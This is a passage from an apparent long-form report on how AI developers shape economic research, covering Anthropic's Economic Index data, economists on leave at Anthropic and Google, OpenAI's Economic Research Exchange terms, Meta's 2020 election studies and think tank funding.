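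The first edition of the Index found that people used Claude for at least three quarters of the tasks in only about 4% of occupations. In its economic scenarios, Anthropic projects that unemployment would stay within its historical range even if AI doubled the normal rate of growth, a much milder outcome than the one Amodei warned about. These results are some evidence that Anthropic's economists can publish work that does not support their chief executive, but they have not contradicted him. As Fortune (2026) notes, Anthropic does not say whether the mild or the harsh scenarios are more likely.

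### What open data can and cannot correct

Outsiders can download much of the data behind the Index. The March 2025 release of Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025) includes each task's share of conversations, its split between automation and augmentation, and code for replicating the report. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic added monthly figures for the API and for chat and Cowork combined. A free software package, *aieconindex*, loads the tables, including breakdowns by country.

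An economist can use these files to check Anthropic's arithmetic, group the tasks differently or compare usage with payroll records, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did. Anthropic would therefore take a considerable risk by misdescribing its own tables.

But the tables contain only totals, so outsiders cannot relabel the conversations. Suppose half of all conversations are automation, and Claude mislabels 20% of these as augmentation and 5% of the rest as automation. The published share of automation would be 42.5% (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05), almost the same as the 43% in the first edition. These error rates are invented, and Handa and colleagues did have people check Claude's labels, but nobody could tell from the totals alone whether the true share was 43% or 50%.

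The privacy threshold also removes rare tasks, which might include the first signs of a new use. Outsiders cannot analyse data that Anthropic never recorded. Mishkin's doubt that chat records can predict layoffs applies here too. More detailed tables of conversations would not remove that doubt; someone would have to survey employers or link the usage data to payroll records.

Anthropic has begun to let outside researchers choose some of the questions studied using its data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that the analyses developers publish often answer the developers' own questions. The company therefore ran a pilot in which research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR designed their own studies of Claude usage and analysed the results. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's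 usage data, and it released the totals for others to use.

The groups still depended on Anthropic. The company chose them, as its appendix to the announcement explains, and collected the data on their behalf. It also carried out privacy and legal reviews, according to Webull, while Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data sharing. A group whose first study embarrassed Anthropic would need the company's permission to do another. Anthropic is still deciding how to expand the programme and could reduce this dependence by letting an outside panel select the studies.

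## Economics professors on leave at Google and Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic and Google hired three prominent economics professors who study advanced AI. All three took leave from their universities, so they keep their titles as professors and have jobs to return to.

### The three hires

The first of these professors was Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who studied financial crises until 2015, when he turned to the economics of AI. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, describes Korinek's two main questions as how to spread the benefits of AGI widely and how to improve the models economists would use to understand it. His latest paper finds that growth could explode in as little as three years if AI fully automated AI research.

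In June 2025, Korinek's business school reported that he would sit on a new council advising Anthropic on AI's economic effects (UVA Darden, 2025). Nine months later, Anthropic announced that he was joining its staff to study how AI could reshape economic activity. He still co-directs a research initiative on the same subject at the University of Virginia.

Alex Imas of the University of Chicago joined Google DeepMind as Director of AGI Economics. Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026) dates the announcement to 8 May. Charles "Chad" Jones of Stanford had joined the Anthropic Institute by early July. According to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, an article from SIEPR, his Stanford institute, Jones has studied both the chance that AI speeds up growth and the chance that it proves catastrophic. He has also studied how "weak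 links", the parts of a work process that lag behind, could hold growth back. Tiku notes that all three had published research on the possible economic benefits of highly advanced AI.

The terms of their leave are mostly private. Anthropic's announcement about Korinek and SIEPR's article about Jones do not mention how long the leave lasts, what the job pays or who approves papers. Carlsmith published the terms he had negotiated with Anthropic, so a new recruit can evidently make such terms public.

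The job descriptions tend to emphasize the distant future. DeepMind's January advertisement for a "Chief AGI Economist" listed "the future of scarcity" among its subjects, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). Pamela Mishkin complained that developers sometimes study a fully automated future and neglect what is happening to workers now. Even an economist with complete freedom to publish could do little to change that if the company had hired her to study AGI.

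### Google's programme for outside economists

Google also has looser ties with economists who stay at their universities. Its *AI & Economy Research Program* lists three academic advisers: Mohamed El-Erian of the Wharton School, Diane Coyle of Cambridge and the Nobel laureate Michael Spence. Google calls them independent and does not say whether it pays them.

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, has a three-year visiting fellowship. He is studying when technology automates expertise and when it makes experts more productive, what this does to wages, and how using AI affects the way people learn skills. These questions are much closer to today's workplaces than AGI economics is. Another group of researchers gets "significant resources" for work on AI and the economy. Google presents all this research on the same page as its spending on AI training and its policy essays, which makes it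 hard to tell the research from the advocacy.

### What each side gains

Data, computing power and pay draw professors to AI developers. The data may matter most to Korinek, because the companies doing AI research have the best evidence on whether AI is speeding it up. He also wanted to influence developers, and told his business school in 2025 that he hoped to inform them about the "economic implications of what they are creating".

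Tiku does not say whether any of the three received stock options, but these could be worth a great deal. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November. Unlike a salary, shares can remain a conflict of interest for years after a professor returns to teaching.

A company gains authority from hiring an outside expert, but that authority should shrink once readers know who the expert's employer is, if they react as people did in the experiment by Barrios and colleagues. Lawmakers may react differently. Stephen Casper, the Harvard professor, told Tiku that a friend on Capitol Hill claims lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation. This claim is third-hand, and it seems to conflict with Brundage's experience that people dismissed warnings from industry as hype. Both could be true, since a lawmaker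 may want to meet someone who has seen the technology up close and still not believe everything they say.

### Papers that employers refuse to publish

Brad Carson, the former university president who told Tiku that tech employers had blocked policy papers, compared the situation to working for Exxon, which would not let its staff write whatever they liked about climate change. He doesn't much blame the companies, which he sees as "not in the business of truth-telling", but he thinks the public loses when they block papers.

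Anthropic and employees of leading AI firms back the political action committee that Carson chairs. His claim helps Anthropic if the firms he declined to name are its rivals, but it is more credible if Anthropic is one of them, because he would then be speaking against his own interest.

The evidence is weak, but it is better than a rumour because Carson describes documents that he has received and that their authors could one day release. The documents are also policy papers, and a company might well refuse to publish an employee's case for a law it opposes but still publish the same employee's estimate of job losses.

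Imas's publications since joining Google are some evidence against a general ban on publishing bad news. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies for managing economic disruption from AI. A Google DeepMind paper with the same title covers twenty-four and warns of "profound, structural displacement of human labour". It recommends building on a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose incomes fall below a set level.

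*The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, October 2026) argued that the economy will change most once AI agents become good at working together, and not just at individual tasks. According to Imas, one result is that AI's impact will probably appear in wages before employment. If so, steady employment figures, which developers like to cite, are less reassuring than they look.

These papers are theory and policy analysis, though, and contain no findings from Google's own records that would embarrass the company. Google may also care more about the remedies the papers propose than about their forecasts. It would presumably rather see governments top up low incomes than restrict automation, so the choice among policies needs closer reading than the warning does. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote the October essay. A co-author that senior can probably help a paper through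 internal review, but junior colleagues may find it hard to argue with him about the conclusions.

### Tenure, reputation and stated aims

The three have university posts to return to, as Ronnie Chatterji at OpenAI does, so they can object with less risk to their careers. If Anthropic blocked one of Jones's papers, he could go back to Stanford and say that it had. But he probably couldn't take the data with him, and a confidentiality agreement might stop him from describing the result. Anthropic would lose a famous employee, and the public still would not see the paper.

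The three also have reputations to protect, and a company that hires someone for their reputation has reason not to ruin it. This mainly deters false results and does little to prevent selective release. If Korinek published a bad estimate, other economists would find the mistake and remember it, but they would not hold a withheld paper against him because they would not know about it.

Both companies say they want the research to be public. A Google spokesperson told Tiku that society needs more data "so decision makers can respond to what's actually happening". Jack Clark, who runs the Anthropic Institute, went further on the podcast Odd Lots in June, criticising the tech industry for telling only optimistic stories about its products and saying his institute should tell "the whole story" (*Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, transcript by The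 Transcript Desk).

One of the hosts then asked whether the public should be comfortable with AI researchers deciding what it gets to know. Clark answered that they should not decide alone, and that the law should eventually require disclosure. A law would be better than a promise of candour because it would also bind Anthropic under later managers. However, the laws he said Anthropic had supported would make companies publish the results of tests on their AI systems, and would not obviously cover an unpublished study of layoffs.

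### Researchers who hope for a job

Casper argues that merely knowing tech companies are recruiting can narrow what academics study and what policies they recommend, even if no company has hired them. In May he publicly vowed never to work for a Big Tech company. He would still accept money from Anthropic or another developer through a third party, partly because federal science funding has become uncertain. He compared refusing all such money to being "a fish who doesn't want to swim in water".

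His direct evidence is his impression of one floor at MIT. He has indirect support from the career pattern among central bank economists and from readers' distrust of authors seeking board seats. Neither finding shows that anyone has softened a paper on AI to please a future employer.

It would also be hard to tell softening from selection, because a company that wants economists who take AGI seriously can hire people who already do. Korinek had been working on AI for a decade when Anthropic hired him, so ambition for that job can hardly explain his choice of subject. Doctoral students would make a better test. A researcher could compare those who apply to developers with similar students who don't, and check whether the applicants' papers became friendlier to the industry in the year before they applied. Selection alone would not explain a change in that year, because it would make the two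 groups differ from the start.

### Fewer trusted experts outside

Molly Kinder, who now runs an organisation studying AI's impact on workers, is fairly optimistic about the new recruits and expects them to push Google and Anthropic to release more data. But she worries about everyone else, because few experts both know the technology deeply and have the trust of the public and other experts. She told Tiku that public debate will suffer if those few can't speak freely.

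Anthropic also hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became director of a Stanford research centre for the social sciences in July 2026 and had left for the company by August, according to Social Science Space (2026). He had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help hold the company to its mission, since January and stepped down when he joined the company.

It is less certain how much this harms public debate, since three hires are a small share of all economists. But fewer economists than it seems both specialise in AI and have no ties to developers. Autor, Coyle and Spence, for example, are all still outside the companies, but all have a connection to Google. The harm also depends on what the recruits are allowed to say in public, and there is one well-documented case of this.

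### Jones at the Federal Reserve

On 9 July 2026, the US Federal Reserve named Jones as one of three leaders of a task force on AI, productivity and jobs, alongside Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive. The Federal Reserve (2026) says its task forces will "operate independently" and follow the evidence. Anthropic told Tiku that Jones serves as an independent expert.

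Six days later, Senator Raphael Warnock asked the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, whether the task force would include anyone with a different view of AI, such as a workers' representative. Warsh replied that one member was an academic. Warnock and five other senators identified the academic as Jones in the Office of Senator Warnock's *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026). They wrote that all three leaders had direct financial ties to the AI industry and asked Warsh to add people who had none.

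Warsh said he had looked for the best experts in the world and wanted them to disagree. These three may well disagree, but people with opposing views on growth can all stand to gain from the same industry. His reply to Warnock also shows that a title can mislead even when nobody hides anything. Warsh answered a question about industry influence by citing Jones's professorship, although the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) states that Jones is on leave at Anthropic.

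In November the task force's work came up at a conference at the San Francisco Fed. Andreessen argued there that regulation and weak competition in health care, education and housing would limit both AI's benefits and its damage to jobs. Jones, whose research on weak links bears directly on this argument, was in the audience but did not speak. Andreessen said this was because Anthropic was preparing to go public (Brown 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*).

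Companies commonly restrict public statements before selling shares, since regulators may treat such statements as promotion. Nothing suggests that Anthropic disliked what Jones would have said, and the restriction was presumably temporary. But his employer's share sale would not have mattered if he had been there purely as an independent expert. This is the best evidence for Kinder's worry, because the audience heard an investor's view of what holds AI back instead of hearing from the economist who had studied it. Jones can still put his view in the task force's report, which is due by the end of the year, though Warsh has warned that some of the reports may be late.

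### "We Must Act Now"

Four days after the Fed's announcement, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a statement on AI and the economy. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Korinek, and Tom Cunningham, the economist who had left OpenAI for the evaluator METR, organised it. The signatories included executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to an AP story in Newsday.

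The four-sentence statement warns that AI may bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time, possibly with large-scale job losses, and calls for institutions that steer AI to complement people. A developer about to sell shares will not object to sixteen Nobel laureates calling its product historic, but it may object to the "guardrails" they ask for. The statement is vague enough that people who disagree about nearly everything else can sign it. Yoshua Bengio signed it in July, and by October he was urging staff to quit the frontier developers.

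The statement is four sentences long and gives no evidence, so its persuasiveness depends mainly on who signed it. The signatories' affiliations therefore matter more than they would in a research paper, which readers can judge partly by its data and methods.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release *We Must Act Now* (2026) is inconsistent in how it reports economists' ties to AI developers. It identifies Korinek as a Virginia professor "currently on leave at Anthropic". It describes Cunningham only as a researcher at METR, although he had worked at OpenAI until ten months earlier. It describes Spence only as a Nobel laureate and emeritus professor. Google lists him as an adviser, but the list is undated and he may have joined after the release. The lab also lists Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief economist among its own people, but their roles there are unclear. None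 of this suggests that a developer wrote the statement, and its warning about jobs would be odd if one had.

### What readers should learn about affiliations

"Professor at Stanford, currently on leave at Anthropic" is accurate, but it puts the university first, and readers could mistake the job for a sabbatical visit. "Economist at Anthropic, on leave from Stanford" is just as short and puts the current employer first. DeepMind Institute, Google's outlet for essays on AGI, does this in Imas's byline, which gives his job at Google DeepMind.

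Past ties are harder to fit into a byline. The American Economic Association's three-year rule would cover Cunningham's time at OpenAI, and it would still apply to Korinek for three years after his last pay from Anthropic. But the rule applies to papers in the association's journals, not to the press releases, Senate hearings and newspaper quotations where most people encounter these economists. The organisers of an open letter could apply the same rule to its online list of signatories, which has room for past ties.

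Readers also need to know whether the employer could have stopped the author from speaking, which they can't learn from a job title. Jones's task force report would need only one sentence saying whether Anthropic saw the draft and whether it could ask for changes.

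## Outside economists using OpenAI's money and data

Economists can also work with a developer without leaving their universities. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange, which gives outside researchers money and some of the company's usage data for a single project. OpenAI wants the programme to produce "credible, independent evidence" on AI and the economy. Its independence will depend largely on who can change or delay a paper, and OpenAI has not specified this in its published terms.

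### What the Exchange offers

In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offers each project a one-time grant of $25,000 for the lead researcher and $7,500 a month for an assistant. A six-month project would receive $70,000 and a twelve-month one $115,000. Researchers also get approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement, but OpenAI rules out sharing conversations "under any circumstances".

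OpenAI's data may well attract economists more than its money does. Google's *AI and economy researchers* lists outside economists who each receive $100,000 to spend as they like, plus computing power and early access to models. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing quantitative social science research* offers early-career researchers up to $200,000 for studies of AI at work. But neither funder can supply records of how people use ChatGPT. Scientists writing for Tech Policy Press criticised OpenAI's grants for mental health research as far too small, because good studies in that field need large samples. That criticism applies less here, since OpenAI has already collected the usage data.

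Some of the research questions OpenAI suggests could produce unwelcome answers. They include which occupations are losing work to AI, how AI changes hiring, and whether firms become dependent on AI platforms. Applicants propose their own questions, but OpenAI judges the proposals partly by their relevance to its team's priorities.

The outside researcher or the assistant must do the analysis and cannot ask OpenAI's economists to run it. This is a safeguard, because someone who works with the data can notice oddities that a table of finished results would not show. However, according to the application form, OpenAI may first give whoever will do the analysis a technical screening.

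In August, OpenAI announced a first cohort of 14 projects by 19 researchers. OpenAI's list includes Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, Edward Miguel of Berkeley, Zoe Cullen of Harvard, and economists in Belgium, France and Japan.

### Accuracy, privacy and "appropriate context"

OpenAI promises researchers independence "in study design and analysis", but not in publication. Researchers must share interim findings with OpenAI's economists and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path". The company will coordinate publication to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

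Checks for privacy and accuracy need not threaten a finding. A reviewer might notice that a row on a small state's hospitals covers only one hospital, and ask the author to merge it with another row. OpenAI's engineers might know that an apparent fall in use came from a broken counter. An outside expert could check either claim against the data.

What counts as context is a matter of judgement. Suppose a paper reports that firms using OpenAI's tools cut junior hiring by 8%. OpenAI could fairly ask the authors to mention that hiring fell across the whole industry. It could also ask them to begin with the productivity gains, avoid the word "displacement", or wait for a companion study on new jobs, and call all of these context. Such requests are no worse than a colleague's comments if the authors can refuse them, but if they can't, OpenAI controls what the public learns from the paper, even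 though the authors designed the study and did the analysis.

In its request for proposals, OpenAI neither claims nor rules out a right to hold a paper back indefinitely. The wording slightly suggests such a right, since applicants must describe what they expect to contribute to "approved public communication". But OpenAI calls all the terms preliminary until both sides sign a contract, and the signed contracts are not public.

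OpenAI has good reason to clarify this. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust in a paper fell by roughly half when a company had the right to review it, and WIRED's sources had already accused OpenAI of favouring positive findings by its own economists.

### A project that finds job losses

An economist at a public university might join the Exchange to study whether accounting firms hire fewer trainees once they use OpenAI's tools. She would receive monthly usage totals for groups of firms and link them to job adverts. After five months, she might find that the firms that use the tools most advertise 15% fewer trainee posts.

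OpenAI paid for the project. The economist has a permanent job and could manage without the $25,000, but her assistant, who prepares the data, has no income other than the monthly payment.

OpenAI selected the economist to study a question she had chosen. Her proposal had to list which analyses were in and out of scope, so if she now wants to know whether the same firms dismissed experienced staff, she may have to ask OpenAI to widen the project.

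OpenAI controls the data and decides which fields the outside economist sees and how many firms are in each group. If the groups are large, she cannot tell whether the firms that cut their adverts were the ones that used the tools most. Another economist who doubted the 15% figure would need a separate agreement with OpenAI to rerun the analysis.

An outside economist's contract determines whether OpenAI can stop her from publishing. Even without a veto, the company learns her result early. If she publishes five months after sharing it, OpenAI has had time to prepare a reply, or its own study that measures something more flattering.

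She is not looking for another job, but her assistant is finishing a doctorate, and OpenAI's economics team takes doctoral students as visiting researchers. He has already passed its technical screening and presented to its staff, so he is well placed to apply.

If no paper appeared, outsiders could not tell whether the data was too coarse or the two sides had never agreed on the context.

### Anthropic's grants to outside economists

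Anthropic (2025) announced its first grants for outside economists in June 2025. Each was worth $10,000 to $50,000, with $5,000 in Claude credits and advice on analysing the Economic Index. Anthropic asked recipients to present their findings within six months, and its description of the programme mentions no review before publication. Anyone can download the Index, so Anthropic could not punish a grantee by withdrawing it, though the public data are totals, which limits what a grantee can study.

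Anthropic then moved to much larger grants. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million, mostly to projects costing $5 million to $30 million. It excludes projects below $1 million because Anthropic found many small grants hard to manage. At those sizes, the money would pay for about seven to forty projects. By comparison, OpenAI's payments would total about $1.6 million if all 14 Exchange projects ran for a full year.

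The fund will test ways of helping people through economic disruption, such as retraining, reformed unemployment insurance, long-term unconditional incomes and guaranteed jobs. Most of these studies depend more on the cooperation of workers and governments than on Claude's usage data, so Anthropic would have little data to withhold. The fund also favours large randomised trials, which leave less room for bias.

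Anthropic still has a lot of influence over the questions. Many of the policies come from its own economic proposals, so it is paying for tests of ideas it already supports. Slowing the spread of AI is not among the suggested topics, though the company welcomes ambitious proposals outside the list. The topics do include taxes on computing power and automation, which could cost Anthropic a lot of money.

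Anthropic wants grantees to tell the public what they are learning at important stages of a project, whereas the Exchange only requires researchers to share interim findings with OpenAI. Anthropic does not say in the agenda whether it has a right to review papers. It has been clearer about a $5 million programme on how AI affects users' wellbeing, promising that grantees will work "fully independently" and publish their work openly.

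In late November, Anthropic's *Economic Futures* page described the fund's priorities but named no recipients. Large grants may also make recipients cautious, whatever their contracts allow. A research institute that depends on $20 million from Anthropic would struggle to replace that money, while an economist who loses a $25,000 grant can usually continue their research.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

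The best-documented precedent for such partnerships comes from social media. In 2020, Facebook (now Meta) began working with 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes during the US election.

Facebook (2020) published much clearer terms than OpenAI has. Under those terms, the company could review papers to remove confidential or personal information, but could not approve or reject them. It also made the standard contract public. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance, and Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the work.

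Meta paid for the research, including recruitment and data collection. The academics took no pay from the company and found other funding for their assistants, but they were not completely independent of Meta. One of the studies, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, lists in its disclosures six outside authors who had received research funding from Meta, presumably for other work. The six include both leaders of the academic team, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker.

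That study removed political adverts from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election and found no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout. Meta's staff wrote the code that prepared the raw data, and the academics reviewed it. Both teams then analysed the results. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis plan, the text and publication.

Wagner sat in on about 350 online meetings and wrote about them in a *Science* commentary, "Independence by Permission". He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but thought the partnership should not be a model for others, because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed. Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the same academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

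*Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Wagner by Hendrix (2023), gives examples. Meta let the academics test a feed that showed the newest posts first but did not let them design new ones. It also refused to give one team data on individual users' connections. After *Science* accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

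Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing those before the rest. The academics agreed, and the advice was sensible, since the experiments were the quickest to analyse and attractive to leading journals. But the first four of 17 planned papers produced headlines suggesting that Facebook had not ruined politics.

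Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, said the four papers added to evidence that the platforms' main features do not, on their own, cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and *Science* thought parts of his statement went beyond the evidence. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers, but held back after Stroud and Tucker objected.

Meta staff outside the research team were not supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication. OpenAI mentions no such restriction in its request for proposals, so its economists could presumably share interim findings with the executives they report to.

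### The feed that changed during the study

One of the four papers, by Guess and colleagues, compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the usual feed, which made Facebook's algorithm look helpful.

During those months, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its feed to limit false claims of election fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the paper did not report these changes. Using another dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

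By a rough calculation, if the newest-first feed had 100 untrustworthy posts, the usual feed had about 59 and would have had about 78 (59/0.76) without a 24% reduction. The gap would then have been 22% instead of 41%. This estimate may overstate the correction, because the changes covered only part of the experiment and the two teams measured untrustworthy content differently. It may understate it, because a surge of election misinformation could have hidden some of the changes' effect.

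The experiment still fairly compares the two feeds as they were that autumn, but it is a poor guide to Facebook's ordinary feed, which probably carried more misinformation than the emergency version.

Guess and colleagues had warned that the results might differ under another ranking system, and they later acknowledged that the emergency changes could have affected them, according to Heiss and Freiling (2026) in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*. An editor at *Science* thought no correction was warranted, according to a news story excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about what it did, and both Meta and the researchers said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. If the researchers did know about the changes, they could have reported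 them, and a stronger contract with Meta would not have prevented the omission.

Two of the academics, González-Bailón and Lazer, answered a broader criticism in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025). They agree that companies have too much power over access to data, but strongly reject the claim that the project let Meta control how the researchers coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues that findings are hard to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own classifiers, the software that sorts its content. Both sides may have a point, since academics can choose every variable and still depend on the company's labels. Exchange researchers could face the same problem because they cannot read the conversations behind OpenAI's usage figures.

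### Contract terms that would help

A developer could waive any right to change or block a paper and keep only the right to comment. Readers would then know that the authors made the final decisions about its content. But the authors could ignore a valid correction, and a developer that cannot control the paper may share less data.

Even a waiver is worth little if the contract defines confidential information too broadly. In 2021, researchers at Princeton turned down Facebook's data on political advertising because the contract let the company remove "Confidential Information" from their findings. The term covered information about Facebook's products and technology, which might have included the ad targeting they planned to study. According to Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project*, Facebook replied that it had never rejected a paper in this kind of review.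 It had told the researchers that a privacy settlement with the US government made the terms non-negotiable, but later conceded that the law did not require them.

A better contract would list exactly what the company may remove, such as personal details, security weaknesses and unreleased products. The company would have to accept that its lawyers might leave something off the list.

A fixed deadline for privacy checks would stop a company from blocking a paper by never finishing its review. The contract could give the company thirty days and allow publication if it doesn't respond. But a rushed reviewer may miss something, and a medical detail can't be made private again once it is public. The company might also protect itself by providing less detailed data, which would weaken every study that used them. The contract could let an independent privacy expert grant a single extension, at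 some extra expense.

Registered analysis plans make it harder for researchers or companies to change a study after seeing an unwelcome result. The Exchange's suggested milestones already include a "design lock", so OpenAI could let researchers publish the locked design with a date. But planning takes time, which is a serious drawback for a project that may last only two months. Researchers who have not seen the data may also plan the wrong analysis, and would then have to explain every change.

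A registered plan also doesn't stop the company from changing its product, as Meta did. If OpenAI raised a usage limit halfway through a study, an economist might mistake the extra messages for a change in how people work. The contract should therefore require the company to keep a dated record of relevant product changes and let the authors publish it. Competitors would read the record too, so OpenAI might insist on delaying publication of some entries.

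A university or statistical agency could hold a copy of the data and decide who may use it. Other economists could then check a finding without the developer's permission. This would require secure servers, specialist staff and probably months of legal work, and it would create another place from which personal data could leak.

The outside body would also depend on the company to send complete data. The faulty Facebook dataset from Social Science One had reached at least 110 researchers before Meta acknowledged the error, according to *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science*.

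The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to share data with approved researchers, but Heiss and Freiling cite early evidence that many platforms reject or delay applications without a clear reason. Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025) argue in *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?* that platforms have strong incentives to comply only partly, even when everyone has agreed on the rules.

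Still, wider access to data helped outsiders question the Meta study. Bagchi and colleagues estimated the 24% fall from a dataset that Meta had shared for general research, and the company did not review their paper. When they published it, Facebook had not updated the dataset since 2022.

A public list of funded projects would be the simplest remedy, and would serve the same purpose as a full list of the studies OpenAI's own team has started. OpenAI already names its researchers, so it would only have to add each project's question, start date and outcome. Rivals might use the list to copy an idea, and a young economist might have to explain publicly why a project failed, even if the reason was mundane.

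Heiss and Freiling go further and suggest that independent agencies collect companies' money and decide which projects receive it. A developer could then no longer match projects to its own data and expertise, and might contribute less. The arrangement would suit Anthropic's fund better than OpenAI's Exchange, because an agency can pay for a trial of retraining without the developer's help but cannot supply ChatGPT's usage data.

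## Nonprofit institutes and the donors behind them

An economist who wants no contract with a developer can work for a nonprofit think tank. Think tanks usually depend on grants from a few foundations, companies and rich people, and some of those donors own part of the industry she studies. Most readers would still call her independent, since no developer pays her salary or approves her papers.

### New America and the fine on Google

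In June 2017, the European Commission fined Google about $2.7 billion for abusing its dominance of internet search. Barry Lynn, who ran Open Markets, a programme on monopoly power at the Washington think tank New America, published a statement applauding the fine.

Google was one of New America's major donors. The New York Times reported that New America had received more than $21 million from Google, Eric Schmidt (the executive chairman of Google's parent company) and Schmidt's family foundation, according to a summary by Santa Clara University. Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017) attributes the whole sum to Google. The difference probably mattered little to New America, because angering Schmidt could have put both Google's money and his own at risk.

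Schmidt told Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president, he was displeased. The statement disappeared from the think tank's website and returned a few hours later without explanation, according to Benton's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, an abridged version of the Times report. A couple of days later, Slaughter called Lynn to her office. A member of the Open Markets team, writing in The Intercept (2017), recalled that within 72 hours Slaughter had told Lynn the whole team had to leave. In an email, she accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole". In another, which Progress Pond quotes from the Times, she told him New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and asked him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others".

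Slaughter called the implication that Google had lobbied for the expulsion "absolutely false". In *New America's Response to the New York Times* (Slaughter, 2017), she wrote that Open Markets had worked there for more than ten years, so Google already knew its views, and that she and Lynn had spent the past two months arranging to make his programme a separate organisation. Her executive vice president called the separation a mutual decision that neither Google nor Schmidt had influenced. Farrell reports in *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee* that Schmidt also denied any link. On Twitter, Slaughter first called the Times article false, then added that its facts were "largely right" but its interpretation was wrong.

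The ten years are a good point in her favour, because a donor that could not bear criticism would presumably have objected sooner. The two months help her less, because she was writing on 30 August, which puts the start of the talks around the end of June, within days of Lynn's statement. Both sides therefore roughly agree on when the split began but disagree about why.

Nobody has produced a request from Google to remove Lynn, and Google may never have made one. Slaughter was responsible for more than 200 employees, many of whom did not work on monopolies but might have lost their funding if Google stopped giving. When one donor supports many programmes, the staff of each have a reason to want their colleagues not to offend that donor.

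New America also said that its funders had no control over the design, analysis or findings of its research. That may have been literally true even in this case, since the statement went back online and the published accounts mention no change to its text. But the authors lost their place at the institute, and a rule against donor control of research does little good if it doesn't also protect the researchers.

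Common Dreams (2017) quotes Lynn as saying that Google was throwing its money around and "pulling the strings". Lynn had his own interest in how people understood the dispute, because he would soon need donors for a new organisation that criticised Google. His account still deserves weight because Slaughter's emails support much of it.

### Who pays METR

METR, the evaluator that Tom Cunningham joined after leaving OpenAI, has tried to avoid New America's position by taking no money from AI companies. METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that a funding initiative at the conference organiser TED had raised about $38 million for METR and RAND, a large policy research institute, to develop tests for dangerous AI capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR.

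METR's other supporters include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the UK's AI Security Institute and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded. METR also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. It accepts "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models, and needs them for much of its work.

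METR has tightened its rule on donations from AI developers' employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to such donations as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier developer.

This refusal may cost METR a lot of money. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Those shares became much easier to sell when Anthropic went public in November. Not all of the money will go to AI policy, but even a small part would be large for a field in which $17 million is a major grant. METR also competes with developers for staff,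 and Barnes wrote that limited funds were holding back its recruiting as the companies' pay rose sharply.

Institutes that accept such gifts will have donors who know the industry well and may want it held to account. They may also have donors whose remaining wealth depends on one company's share price. An institute that receives shares also has a financial interest in that price until it sells them.

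### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

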